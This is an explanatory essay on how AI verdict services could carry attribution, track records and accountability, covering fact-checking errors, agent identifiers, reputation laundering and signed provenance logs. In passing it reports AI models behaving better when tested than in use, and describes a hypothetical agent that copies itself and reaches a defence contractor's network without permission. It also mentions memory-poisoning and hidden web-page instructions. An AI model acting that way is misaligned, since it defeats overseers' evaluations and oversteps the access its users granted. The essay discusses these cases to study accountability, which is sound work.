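# Attribution and reputational stake for AI verdicts

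## What a named author adds to a verdict

A verdict is a judgement offered for others to rely on, such as that a claim is false, a proof is correct, or a restaurant is worth the money. Most readers cannot check a verdict or don't take the time to, so they look at its source. When the source is human, they can usually find out a good deal about it. AI systems now give verdicts too, in chatbots, search engines and fact-checking services, and it is far less clear what readers could examine about them. The practices that make a human source worth trusting developed around people and institutions. Some should transfer to machines and some may not, so it helps to look first at what they do for human verdicts.

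When social media posts named two police officers as having taken part in the arrest of Henry Nowak, Sian Bayley, a journalist at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reported that the names were wrong. A reader who knows nothing about the arrest can still consider Bayley's record, because Bayley publishes under the same name each time and shows past work on a personal website. One investigation, of fake videos about supposed new British laws, led TikTok to take down 18 accounts. Another piece covered Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had told users that an AI-generated image appeared genuine.

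A reader who thinks the article is mistaken can also complain through a published process. According to Full Fact's *Feedback and corrections*, a senior member of staff periodically reviews the replies to all complaints, and the charity reports on them to its cross-party board of trustees. If the subject of an article is still unhappy, the charity offers an internal review, and the trustees can appoint an independent person to look again. Full Fact records its mistakes, with dates, in its *Corrections Log*. An entry from January 2026 corrects the size of the National Forest from 200 miles to 200 square miles. Under its *Corrections Policy*, the American fact-checking site Lead Stories also rewrites an article's headline if the conclusion changes, because the headline includes the conclusion.

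Finally, the author would suffer from being wrong. A journalist who corrects other people for naming the wrong officers, and then makes the same mistake, would be embarrassed and might damage their career.

Attribution is a checkable link between a verdict and whoever or whatever produced it; here it is a byline. A track record is the scored history of a source's past verdicts. A stake is something of value that a party loses if its verdict proves wrong or careless. By this definition, Bayley has a body of work but not quite a track record, since nobody has counted how many of the articles were right. The corrections log can't replace that count because it contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

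The same goes for most of what newspapers tell readers about their reporters. Scire (2024) described how The New York Times, facing mistrust of the media and a rise in AI-generated news, gave hundreds of its journalists longer profile pages, with sections on what they cover and a new emphasis on the paper's ethical guidelines. Edmund Lee, an editor at the paper, explained in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Building reader trust with enhanced reporter bios* that readers tend to assume all reporters are generalists, and that when a newspaper does not explain how it works, they guess, often wrongly. Such a profile helps a reader judge whether the reporter is likely to know the subject, but it does not include a figure for how often the reporter has been right.

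### Informing strangers and disciplining authors

Reputation helps strangers judge what to expect. If a restaurant critic's past recommendations were mostly good, someone who has never met the critic can expect the next one to be good too. Reputation also gives the critic a reason to be careful. The critic goes back for a second meal before writing because a careless review would lose the critic readers.

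The disciplining job has a simple arithmetic. Suppose that careful checking costs an author *c* in time and trouble and lowers the chance of error by *e*. Suppose also that somebody exposes an error with probability *d*, and that exposure costs the author *L*. An author who weighs only these costs will check when

*c* < *d* × *e* × *L*.

Suppose an extra phone call takes £30 worth of a journalist's time and cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%, and half of all errors come to light. The call then pays for itself only if exposure would cost the journalist more than £1,000, though most journalists would make the call anyway out of conscience. A penalty of any size has no effect if nobody looks for errors, because *d* is then zero, or if the author cannot do better by trying, because *e* is then zero.

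Reputation can help buyers learn what kind of seller they face, and it can motivate sellers to make an effort. It can do either without the other. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation mechanism design in Online trading environments with pure moral hazard*, studied markets in which everyone already knows each seller's costs and abilities but buyers cannot fully observe sellers' effort. Although buyers there have nothing to learn about what kind of seller they face, a feedback system is still useful because it can induce sellers to make the effort as often as possible.

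A cook who knows that an oven thermometer reads ten degrees high can still use it well, and penalties would not make the thermometer more accurate. An AI system whose configuration stays fixed (the same model weights, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code) is more like the thermometer than the critic. Its score on a thousand claims is a fair guide to its next verdict on a similar claim, even though the system has nothing to lose. That lack of stake is one reason to doubt that an AI agent can ground a reputation by itself. Any discipline has to act on the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and offers its verdicts, because an operator can lose customers and can change the system to keep them.

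A human critic's track record is hard to separate from their reputational stake. If the critic built a good record while an editor was watching, that record may stop being a good guide once the editor leaves. A fixed AI system doesn't have this problem, but its operator can replace the model overnight and keep the name.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

How much does a record tell a stranger, compared with everything else the stranger might consider? The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up a hard version of this question. Two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and a novice who has no usable opinions on the subject must decide which of them to believe. Goldman separates real experts, who have a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions, from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be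 experts whether or not they are. The novice sees reputations and wants to know about the real thing. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

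Arguments are less useful to novices than they seem, because a novice usually cannot tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice has some evidence of which side knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without it. The warning applies with more force to language models, which can very easily produce fluent arguments on either side of a question.

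Agreement has its own trap. A guru's thousand followers all agree with the guru, and they add nothing. Suppose a first expert, X, believes some hypothesis *H*, and the novice then learns that a second expert, Y, believes it too. Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it is false, given that X already believes it:

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

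Someone who did a separate experiment, or who went through X's reasons and could have rejected them, passes this test, but a follower who would have copied X either way does not. For the same reason, asking one AI model the same question five times may remove some random slips, but it leaves every error the model makes consistently. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A bias shared by a whole field will therefore affect its credentials too.

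Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published reports on new cancer drugs by source of funding. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that novices can check some past answers even in a field they cannot judge, because a question can be out of their reach at one time and easy at another. Few people in the year 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. If the same person keeps getting such questions right in advance, and the questions have too many possible answers for luck to explain it, a novice can infer that the person is an expert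 without having any expertise in the field. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom that expert has trained or recommends.

Goldman acknowledges the limits of relying on track records. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often the expert witnesses have been right, and most people with a question are in a similar position. Such records are rare because hardly anybody keeps them for human experts. An AI system can answer thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon, so it could give novices better evidence of its track record than most human experts ever have.

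A byline is little evidence by itself, but a reader needs it to look up most of this evidence, including a source's credentials, funding and past errors. A reader can still examine the argument itself if it is unsigned.

### Three kinds of verdict without a byline

If names matter this much, it should be surprising that people trust so many verdicts from authors they cannot identify.

The Economist prints almost all its articles unsigned. The practice began partly as a trick by the founder, James Wilson, who wrote nearly all of the first issues and used "we" to suggest a larger staff. The paper now defends anonymity on the grounds that many people shape each article and that what is written matters more than who wrote it. The publication's name takes the place of the writer's, and the paper has set up checks to support this. A research department checks every article, as far as it can against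 original sources, and staff must resolve all queries before publication. The editor-in-chief keeps a register of journalists' outside interests, and those who break the rules on conflicts can lose their jobs. Published corrections online are meant to note what was wrong, what changed and when. The paper says that, being anonymous, it has "to be especially beyond reproach". Angel Arrese of the University of Navarra, quoted by Talking Biz News, says one benefit of the system is that every text can be checked and improved collectively.

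The arrangement seems to work. Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, reported that the paper had 1.25 million subscribers and that staff have long complained that anonymity makes it harder to get on television or to attract another employer. One would expect this if the reputation has gone to the paper rather than the writers. Readers can still hold the paper accountable for what it has published, and the editors, who know who wrote each article, can deal with the writer. The paper has recently started to put its journalists on video under their own names, so even here anonymity is under some commercial pressure.

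In anonymous peer review, specialists tell a journal whether a paper deserves publication, and readers usually never learn who they were. Courts still give the process some weight. Goldman notes that in 1993 the United States Supreme Court included peer review and publication among four criteria for admitting scientific testimony, none of them necessary or sufficient. The editor's knowledge of who the reviewers are takes the place of public names. The editor chooses the reviewers and can stop asking the bad ones, and the journal puts its own reputation behind the decision. This fails when the editor is wrong about who the reviewers are. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued retraction guidelines in September 2025 that cover compromised peer review and explicitly mention fake reviewers (Library Learning Space, 2025).

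A machine-checked proof needs less trust in people than either of these. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, confirms that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel, the part of the program that determines whether a proof is accepted, is small enough for specialists to inspect. Anyone with a computer can run the check again, so it hardly matters whether the author was a famous mathematician, a student or an AI system. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, and computers confirmed it in 2014.

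Repeatable checking replaces the name here, though not completely. A proof assistant establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the English headline, and an error in one definition can result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. More importantly, most verdicts can't be checked by a program that applies fixed rules. For example, no such program can settle whether a police officer was present at an arrest.

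### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific journals decided early that an AI system could not be named as an author. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to meet four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

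AI systems fail the last condition. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January, and its current guidance, *Use of AI by Authors*, advises journals not to list chatbots and other AI tools as authors because such tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality" of a paper. COPE (2023) gives the same reason and adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Both bodies hold the human authors responsible for whatever the AI produced. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, considers more capable tools that can carry out research independently, and still denies them authorship because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions.

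This reasoning concerns the disciplining role of a named author. ICMJE warns that AI output can be wrong, incomplete or biased, but it gives this as a reason for humans to review the output. The bar on authorship would still apply if an AI system made half as many mistakes as its human colleagues. The rule therefore leaves open whether an AI system could have an informative track record. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people who use AI should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. This disclosure attributes work to the tool without making it an author, and provides some of the information needed for a track record.

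An AI service that wanted readers to trust its verdicts on the grounds they have for trusting a good fact-checker, or a good unsigned newspaper, would need:

- a name that goes on referring to the same thing;
- a link between each verdict and that name which outsiders can check;
- an advance statement of the questions the system can competently judge;
- a scored record of its past verdicts, with the failures included;
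- some protection against operators who drop a bad record or fake a good one;
- somebody who receives complaints, and a habit of correcting and withdrawing verdicts in public;
- a person or organisation that loses something when a verdict is wrong or careless;
- readers who take notice of any of this.

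## Choosing what the name refers to

In February 2026 Full Fact started asking chatbots about the claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles on them. A reporter would put a neutral question, of the kind a reader might ask, to ChatGPT, Grok and several of Google's Gemini models. Over five months the charity recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

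OpenAI and Google replied that Full Fact had tested the wrong thing. OpenAI pointed out that the charity had used an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model, and so had not tested ChatGPT as most people use it. It also said the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures and videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and the developer channel was unrepresentative, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. X did not respond.

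These replies may well be correct. A chatbot's website can run a newer model than the API, with different instructions and a search tool. But Full Fact used the API because it could not tell which versions people were getting in the apps, and the replies do not help anyone find out. Google's retest is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fact-checks were online by then, and some models in Full Fact's own trial had switched to correct answers once there was an article to cite. So there is no agreement about what the 39 listed errors count against.

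A record belongs to whatever the name on it refers to. "Gemini" could refer to a website, a family of models, or one particular model. A company that can choose among these after seeing the results can disown almost any error.

### Five possible bearers

An AI verdict service could attach its record to any of five things.

| Bearer | What stays constant | What can change unseen | Who could answer for it |
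|---|---|---|---|
| A single session | The user and the conversation so far | Little, but the session soon ends | The operator, if it kept the logs |
| A model version | The weights | Instructions, tools, memory | The developer, who may never have seen the verdict |
| A persona or brand | The name and perhaps the manner | Everything that produces the verdicts | The brand's owner |
| A full configuration | Weights, instructions, tools, memory and code | Whatever the tools retrieve | The operator who put it together |
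| The operator | Legal identity | The whole AI system | The operator |

None of these works well both for predicting verdicts and for holding someone accountable. A full configuration is the best guide to the next verdict, but nobody can complain to a configuration or fine it. An operator can receive complaints and pay fines, but it can also replace the whole system overnight. Most people mean the brand when they say they asked Grok, but the brand alone guarantees almost nothing about how Grok will answer tomorrow.

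Even a configuration is not entirely fixed. If a system searches the web, its answers depend on what is there that day, so the same model with the same instructions can be wrong about a picture on Monday and right on Thursday. If it keeps a memory of past conversations, its configuration changes after each one. An operator who wants a stable record would have to freeze the memory or clear it between verdicts.

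### From tail numbers to agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts with the smallest of these bearers. It proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session, and compares this ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747. Regulators and airlines can use a tail number to look up that aircraft's maintenance and past incidents, as well as facts about 747s in general. An AI system's ID would have one part that every instance of the system shares and another that is unique to the instance. It would link to a document describing the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

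The proposal is mostly about investigating harm. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make the calls. If the telephone company has recorded each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

For a track record, the shared part of the identifier matters more, because few chat sessions produce enough verdicts to score. Chan and colleagues say that this part should change whenever the underlying model changes, including when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples). ChatGPT would therefore have different IDs when running on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They admit that the linked documents may become outdated. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

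Some later proposals put more weight on the operator. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Each agent would have a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate, that a registry could trace to a legally responsible person or company. A separate profile would list the models the agent uses, the tests those models have been through and the agent's provider. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reported on GLEIF's similar idea for payments. GLEIF is the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers.

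Practical work on identifying AI agents is at an early stage. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the American government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported that engineers at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, were still discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. Flanagan worries that these identifiers could expose the people behind the agents, such as someone hiding a job search from their employer. Published verdicts can mostly avoid this problem because the label can name the service and its configuration without naming the person who asked, though an ID for each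 session would make this harder.

### Why an agent may be unable to hold a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, think that the trouble goes deeper than missing identifiers. They argue that an agent built on a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have a reputation. They describe reputation as a loop: someone acts, other people judge the action and reward or punish it, the judgements add up to a reputation, and the reputation affects who gets the next task. Drawing on biology, game theory and economics, they list eight conditions that the loop needs:

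- **Persistent identity.** The party that earned the rating must still be there when people rely on it.
- **Behavioural continuity.** Past behaviour must predict future behaviour.
- **Iteration.** The same parties must deal with each other repeatedly, so that there is a future worth protecting.
- **Memory.** Both the rated party and the community must retain what happened.
- **Observability.** Other people must see what the party did, or get reliable reports of it.
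- **Sensitivity to sanctions.** A bad reputation must hurt enough to change behaviour.
- **Costly identity.** A new name must be expensive, or offenders will simply take one.
- **Social learning.** Others must see what happened to the offender and adjust their own conduct.

One of these has a precise form. In a model by Nowak and Sigmund, people help strangers because onlookers may help them later. Cooperation can last only if

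*q* > *c* / *b*,

where *q* is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions back to the human body, which persists, can suffer and is very hard to copy. An agent has no body, and they describe four ways it falls short.

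An agent has no clear boundary. It is an assembly of model weights, prompts, memory, tools and controlling code, and someone can replace any of these while the name stays the same. Philosophers have long asked whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. The same question applies to an agent, whose operator can replace every component between one customer and the next.

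Its character is also inconsistent. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Models drift from their trained manner in some long conversations, and some behave well under evaluation but differently elsewhere.

Punishment has no lasting effect on a model, because its weights do not change while it is in use. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent may sound contrite and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. An external memory could preserve the lesson, but operators can edit such memories and attackers can plant false ones, as one attack did 98.2% of the time.

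Finally, an agent is not unique. An operator can delete a disgraced one and start an identical one in seconds.

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to launder an AI agent's reputation. In config-swap laundering, the operator keeps a trusted name and changes the system behind it. In clean-slate laundering, the operator drops a name with a bad reputation and starts a new agent. In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, perhaps by training an imitation on its answers, then modifies the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

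Config-swapping is the most troubling of these for a verdict service because it can happen without bad intent. Cloud companies routinely update the models behind their products without notice. Hu and colleagues reject the comparison with tail numbers because an agent's configuration can change silently, whereas an airframe is physically stable, and modifying one requires recertification and leaves traces. The 2024 proposal called for a new system ID when the model changes, but a reader would still need proof that the operator had complied.

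Fork laundering is less clear-cut, because an exact copy of a good fact-checking system, with the same tools and instructions, would be just as accurate as the original, and the original's record would be a fair guide to it. Fork laundering is deceptive when someone modifies the copy or passes off a rough imitation as the original.

### Does the argument reach the operator?

The eight conditions mix reputation's two purposes, disciplining the agent and informing readers. Discipline requires sensitivity to sanctions, social learning and the agent's own memory, but the oven thermometer is useful without any of them. To inform readers, a record needs a bearer that persists and keeps behaving similarly, and someone who observes and records the results. Frozen weights make an agent impossible to punish, but they help inform readers because they keep its behaviour similar.

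Hu and colleagues say that drift, silent updates and detachable memory degrade this kind of reliance. That is weaker than their claim that trust in an agent's commitments is impossible. An operator could also avoid much of the degradation by not changing the system.

They recommend cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Their own remedy also implies that the reputation carries information, since otherwise there would be no reason to reset it.

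A fixed configuration can still mislead. It may be asked harder questions than before, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page it reads. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its test scores will overstate how well it normally behaves, which is a good reason to score the verdicts it gives in ordinary use.

Hu and colleagues would prefer to make reputation unnecessary by monitoring agents in real time and stopping them when they break the rules. That could work well for an agent that spends money, because software can check whether a payment is over the limit. It is much less useful for verdicts, because a monitor that could tell whether each verdict was true would itself be the fact-checker, and readers would want to know its record.

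Corporations have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues respond that there are people behind a corporation: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. I think this is right, but it supports the other side.

If corporate reputation works because people behind the company have something to lose, it can work just as well for a company that publishes AI verdicts.

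Hu and colleagues separately address the suggestion that we just hold the operator accountable. They accept that this works today, when most AI services have an identifiable operator, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents. The human at the end of the chain then becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case there is no human, as with an abandoned agent that is still running, or one that earns enough to pay for its own computing.

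A small fact-checking site that rents its model from a large AI company cannot inspect or repair the model, but it can test the model on claims with known answers, restrict it to subjects where it does well, or stop publishing. Readers are therefore right to blame the site for bad verdicts, just as customers are right to blame a restaurant for serving bad oysters it did not grow. The crumple-zone worry, that people will be blamed for failures they had little control over, is stronger for an employee whose job is to approve a thousand AI verdicts a day.

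Readers can choose not to rely on a verdict that nobody stands behind. The victim of a runaway agent has no such choice, and neither does the subject of a verdict. If an ownerless agent falsely accused a restaurant of poisoning its customers, the restaurant would have nobody to sue.

The argument defeats a record attached only to an agent's name, but not one attached to an operator who can be found or to a configuration that outsiders can verify. Hu and colleagues are right to warn that a score for an agent can draw blame away from its operator. The replies to Full Fact show how this might happen. If the 39 errors are attributed to particular versions, Google can say that the versions are old. That is a poor excuse if Google's share of the errors is attributed to Google, because it was still supplying those models. The versions' age is still relevant to anyone who wants to know how accurate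 the website is.

### A company run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of operator. In its hypothetical example, someone lets an AI agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

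Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who might be responsible. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself, as something with stable and coherent goals that the law could influence directly. Thick identity is hard to establish because agents can copy themselves, work in swarms with models from other companies, and change piece by piece until little of the original remains.

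Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and its cryptographic keys. The AI that held the main key could act for the company and give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every official action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace it to the company and then to its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

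Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs a way to deter AI agents themselves, not just their owners. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who commits a murder. Walmart could rarely have foreseen or prevented it, so the law also needs a way to deter the employee. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the law could deter it by taking these away. The AIs in charge of an A-corp would then have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

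This view directly challenges the claim that sanctions require a body that can suffer. It holds that an agent only has to pursue a goal and take account of whatever would get in its way. The agent need not learn from past punishments if it can predict the next one. A fact-checking agent that could choose how many sources to consult might check more when errors carried larger penalties. It is not known whether real agents would respond reliably enough, and the prediction that A-corps would organise themselves into coherent agents is untested.

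Even if this is correct, coherent goals don't make verdicts accurate. An A-corp could consistently pursue the goal of selling flattering restaurant reviews. It would also be designed to survive the replacement of every model inside it, so, like any operator, it would be a good place to send a complaint but a poor guide to how the next verdict will be made. Hu and colleagues themselves call the proposal a constructive complement to their argument.

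Others doubt that the law needs such an entity. A legal article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law can hold people and companies accountable for what agents do, and that people might shift their own liability onto AI legal persons.

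In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable for the harm its agents cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), written by the inventors of the A-corp, criticizes the bill for including no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. Even with the label in the company's name, a victim may be unable to work out which company's agents were responsible.

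### A service that changes its model in July

Suppose a fact-checking service starts the year with Model A, switches to the cheaper Model B in July, and gives Model B a better search tool in October. Suppose also that the claims it checks are equally hard all year and that somebody eventually establishes the right answer to each one.

| Period | Configuration | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
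| January to June | Model A | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% |
| July to September | Model B | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| October to December | Model B with better search | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |

At the end of December, a reader wants to know how far to trust the next verdict. The answer depends on the bearer:

- **Session:** a single conversation may contain one or two verdicts, so its record is almost useless.
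- **Model version:** Model A scores 90% and Model B 87.5%. The reader might conclude that the service was better off with Model A, although it has never been more accurate than it is now.
- **Brand or operator:** the record is 10,650 correct out of 12,000, or about 89%, which is too low for the current system.
- **Full configuration:** the record is 95%, which is the right figure.

In the summer the operator's record is misleading in the other direction. If 800 of July's 1,000 verdicts are correct, the operator's figure falls only from 90% to 88.6%, while the new configuration gets one verdict in five wrong. This is config-swap laundering, even if the operator only wanted to save money. A record attached to the configuration would start at zero on 1 July and show the problem within weeks, if the right answers came in quickly enough.

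The operator could also have tested Model B on the 6,000 earlier claims before switching. It would have had to keep the published answers from Model B, or the test would have had the same weakness as Google's retest.

Suppose somebody complains in November about a verdict from August. The session is over and the configuration that produced the verdict is no longer running. The developer of Model B may never have heard of the service. Only the operator can look up the logs, correct the verdict and apologise.

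The service therefore needs a two-part name, with one part for the operator and one for the configuration. Each verdict would carry both, and the operator's page would list every configuration it had used, with separate scores. A reader in July would see that the current configuration had no record yet, and could check how the operator's earlier changes had turned out.

Keeping the operator's part of the name also prevents operators from escaping a bad record. If a reputation reset whenever the configuration changed, an operator could change one line of the prompt and start again at zero. With both parts in the name, the old scores would remain on the operator's page.

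Deciding how large a change should count as a new configuration is harder, and Hu and colleagues list it as an open problem. If every corrected typo in the instructions starts a new record, no record will be long enough to mean much. If the operator decides which changes are minor, it can hide an important one among them. One compromise is to log every change, run the old and new versions on the same set of claims, and combine their records only if the results are close.

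## Tying each verdict to its source

Naming the operator and configuration behind a verdict helps only if outsiders can check where the verdict came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Otherwise, anyone could attribute a made-up verdict to a fact-checking service, and the service could rewrite an old verdict and deny the change. Evidence of a verdict's origin and any later changes is usually called provenance.

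It is easy and cheap to prove that an operator issued a verdict. It is much harder to prove which AI model produced it.

### From a sentence to a signed record

The operator starts by hashing the verdict. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. An operator can therefore publish a document's hash today and the document next year, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed.

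A verdict service needs at least three hashes. The first covers the text of the verdict. The second covers the evidence, which is stored as copies of the pages and pictures the system consulted because web pages change. The third covers the configuration, which lets the operator commit to its instructions without showing them to competitors. But a service that rents its model has no access to the weights, so it can only record the version name its supplier gives.

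Next, the operator signs the record digitally with a private key, which it keeps secret. Only that key can produce the signature, but anyone can use the matching public key, which the operator publishes, to check that the signature belongs to this exact record. The check fails if anything in the record has changed, even a comma.

The reader has to get the public key from somewhere other than the record, or a forger could invent a pair of keys and supply both the fake verdict and the key that confirms it. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft standard for logging the history of AI agents, reports that two outside reviewers of its checking program each found, within a day, a different case in which the program relied on a key that came with the record it was checking.

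The operator could still wait until the facts were known, then sign a correct verdict and backdate it. To prevent this, it sends the record's hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. This shows that the record existed by then.

Finally, the operator enters the record in an append-only log, a public list in which nobody can change or remove an entry without being caught. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old verdict changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The operator could hide the change by recomputing every later entry, so outside witnesses regularly sign the latest state of the log and keep copies, which a rewritten log will not match.

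Readers can check that a verdict is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. To prove that one verdict is among *n* entries, the software supplies about log₂ *n* hashes. For the service with 12,000 verdicts a year, that is 14 hashes, or less than half a kilobyte. Browsers already rely on logs like this to catch fraudulent website certificates.

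### One complete record

Here is what the fact-checking service from the earlier example might publish in December about the picture of the Ryanair cabin window. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 2026-11482 | Which verdict this is |
| Claim | "This photo shows a real Ryanair cabin window" | What the system judged |
| Verdict | False, 93% confident | What to score later |
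| Hash of full text | 7c1e…a904 | Whether the wording has changed |
| Hash of evidence | d25b…03f7 | Whether the saved picture and pages are the originals |
| Operator | Example Checks Ltd | Who answers complaints |
| Configuration | No. 14, hash 91ae…5c20 | Whether the operator has since changed its instructions, tools or settings |
| Model, as the supplier names it | Model B | Nothing, without further proof |
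| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC | Compare with the outside timestamp |
| Previous record | Hash 40f8…be16 | Whether the chain is intact |
| Operator's signature | 3a97…d1c2 | Whether the operator issued all of the above |
| Outside timestamp | 14:06 UTC, signed | Whether the record existed by then |
| Log proof | 14 hashes | Whether the record is in the public log |

A computer can create all this in a fraction of a second, and a browser could run the checks just as quickly. If the service later corrected the verdict, it would add a new entry that pointed back to this one.

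A log cannot show a verdict that the operator never entered. *The Agent Record* partly addresses this by having the log's keeper issue a signed receipt for each entry it accepts. If the entry never appears, whoever holds the receipt can publish the receipt. A verdict service could promise to log every verdict within an hour of signing it. Any reader with a signed verdict that was not logged in time could then prove that the service had broken its promise.

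Standards for such records are still drafts. The system in *The Agent Record* already runs for more than 600 agents and signs a new state of its log every five minutes. But nobody has yet built an independent checking program from the published description, and the maintainers' audit found that forged proofs would have passed in logs with more than about four billion entries. The draft requires each agent's record to state who holds its private key, because a platform that holds the key can sign in the agent's name.

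*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes something similar with more emphasis on ownership. An agent's ID would be the hash of a founding document that names its owner, and a sale would create a new ID. Every action would produce a signed record containing the previous record's hash, and auditors would treat a missing link as evidence of forgery or omission. The agent keeps its ID for as long as it operates, so a verdict service would need to record the configuration separately. That version of the draft was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

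### What gets lost when someone copies a verdict

A signed record is useful to people who read the verdict on the operator's website, but many will see it elsewhere, in a screenshot or a personal message.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the aim as giving people cryptographically verifiable information that they can assess under a defined trust model. Camera makers and photo-editing software use these credentials, and Anthropic attaches them to image files that its Claude models produce. A credential can show who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since. But the credential is stored in the file's metadata, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that it can be lost when someone takes a screenshot, converts the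 file or saves it again.

Plain text has no metadata, so if someone copies "False: this picture is AI-generated" into a chat, only the characters go with it. A background document for the Unicode Consortium, which standardises text characters, describes C2PA's way around this. Unicode has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write the whole credential in them and hide it in the text. The credential can then survive copying and pasting.

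This solution is awkward because a credential of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a five-word verdict, and an app that limits message length or filters out unusual characters would destroy the credential. Copying only the visible text or retyping it would also lose the credential. The C2PA specification reserves this method for cases where no other way of embedding the credential is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method.

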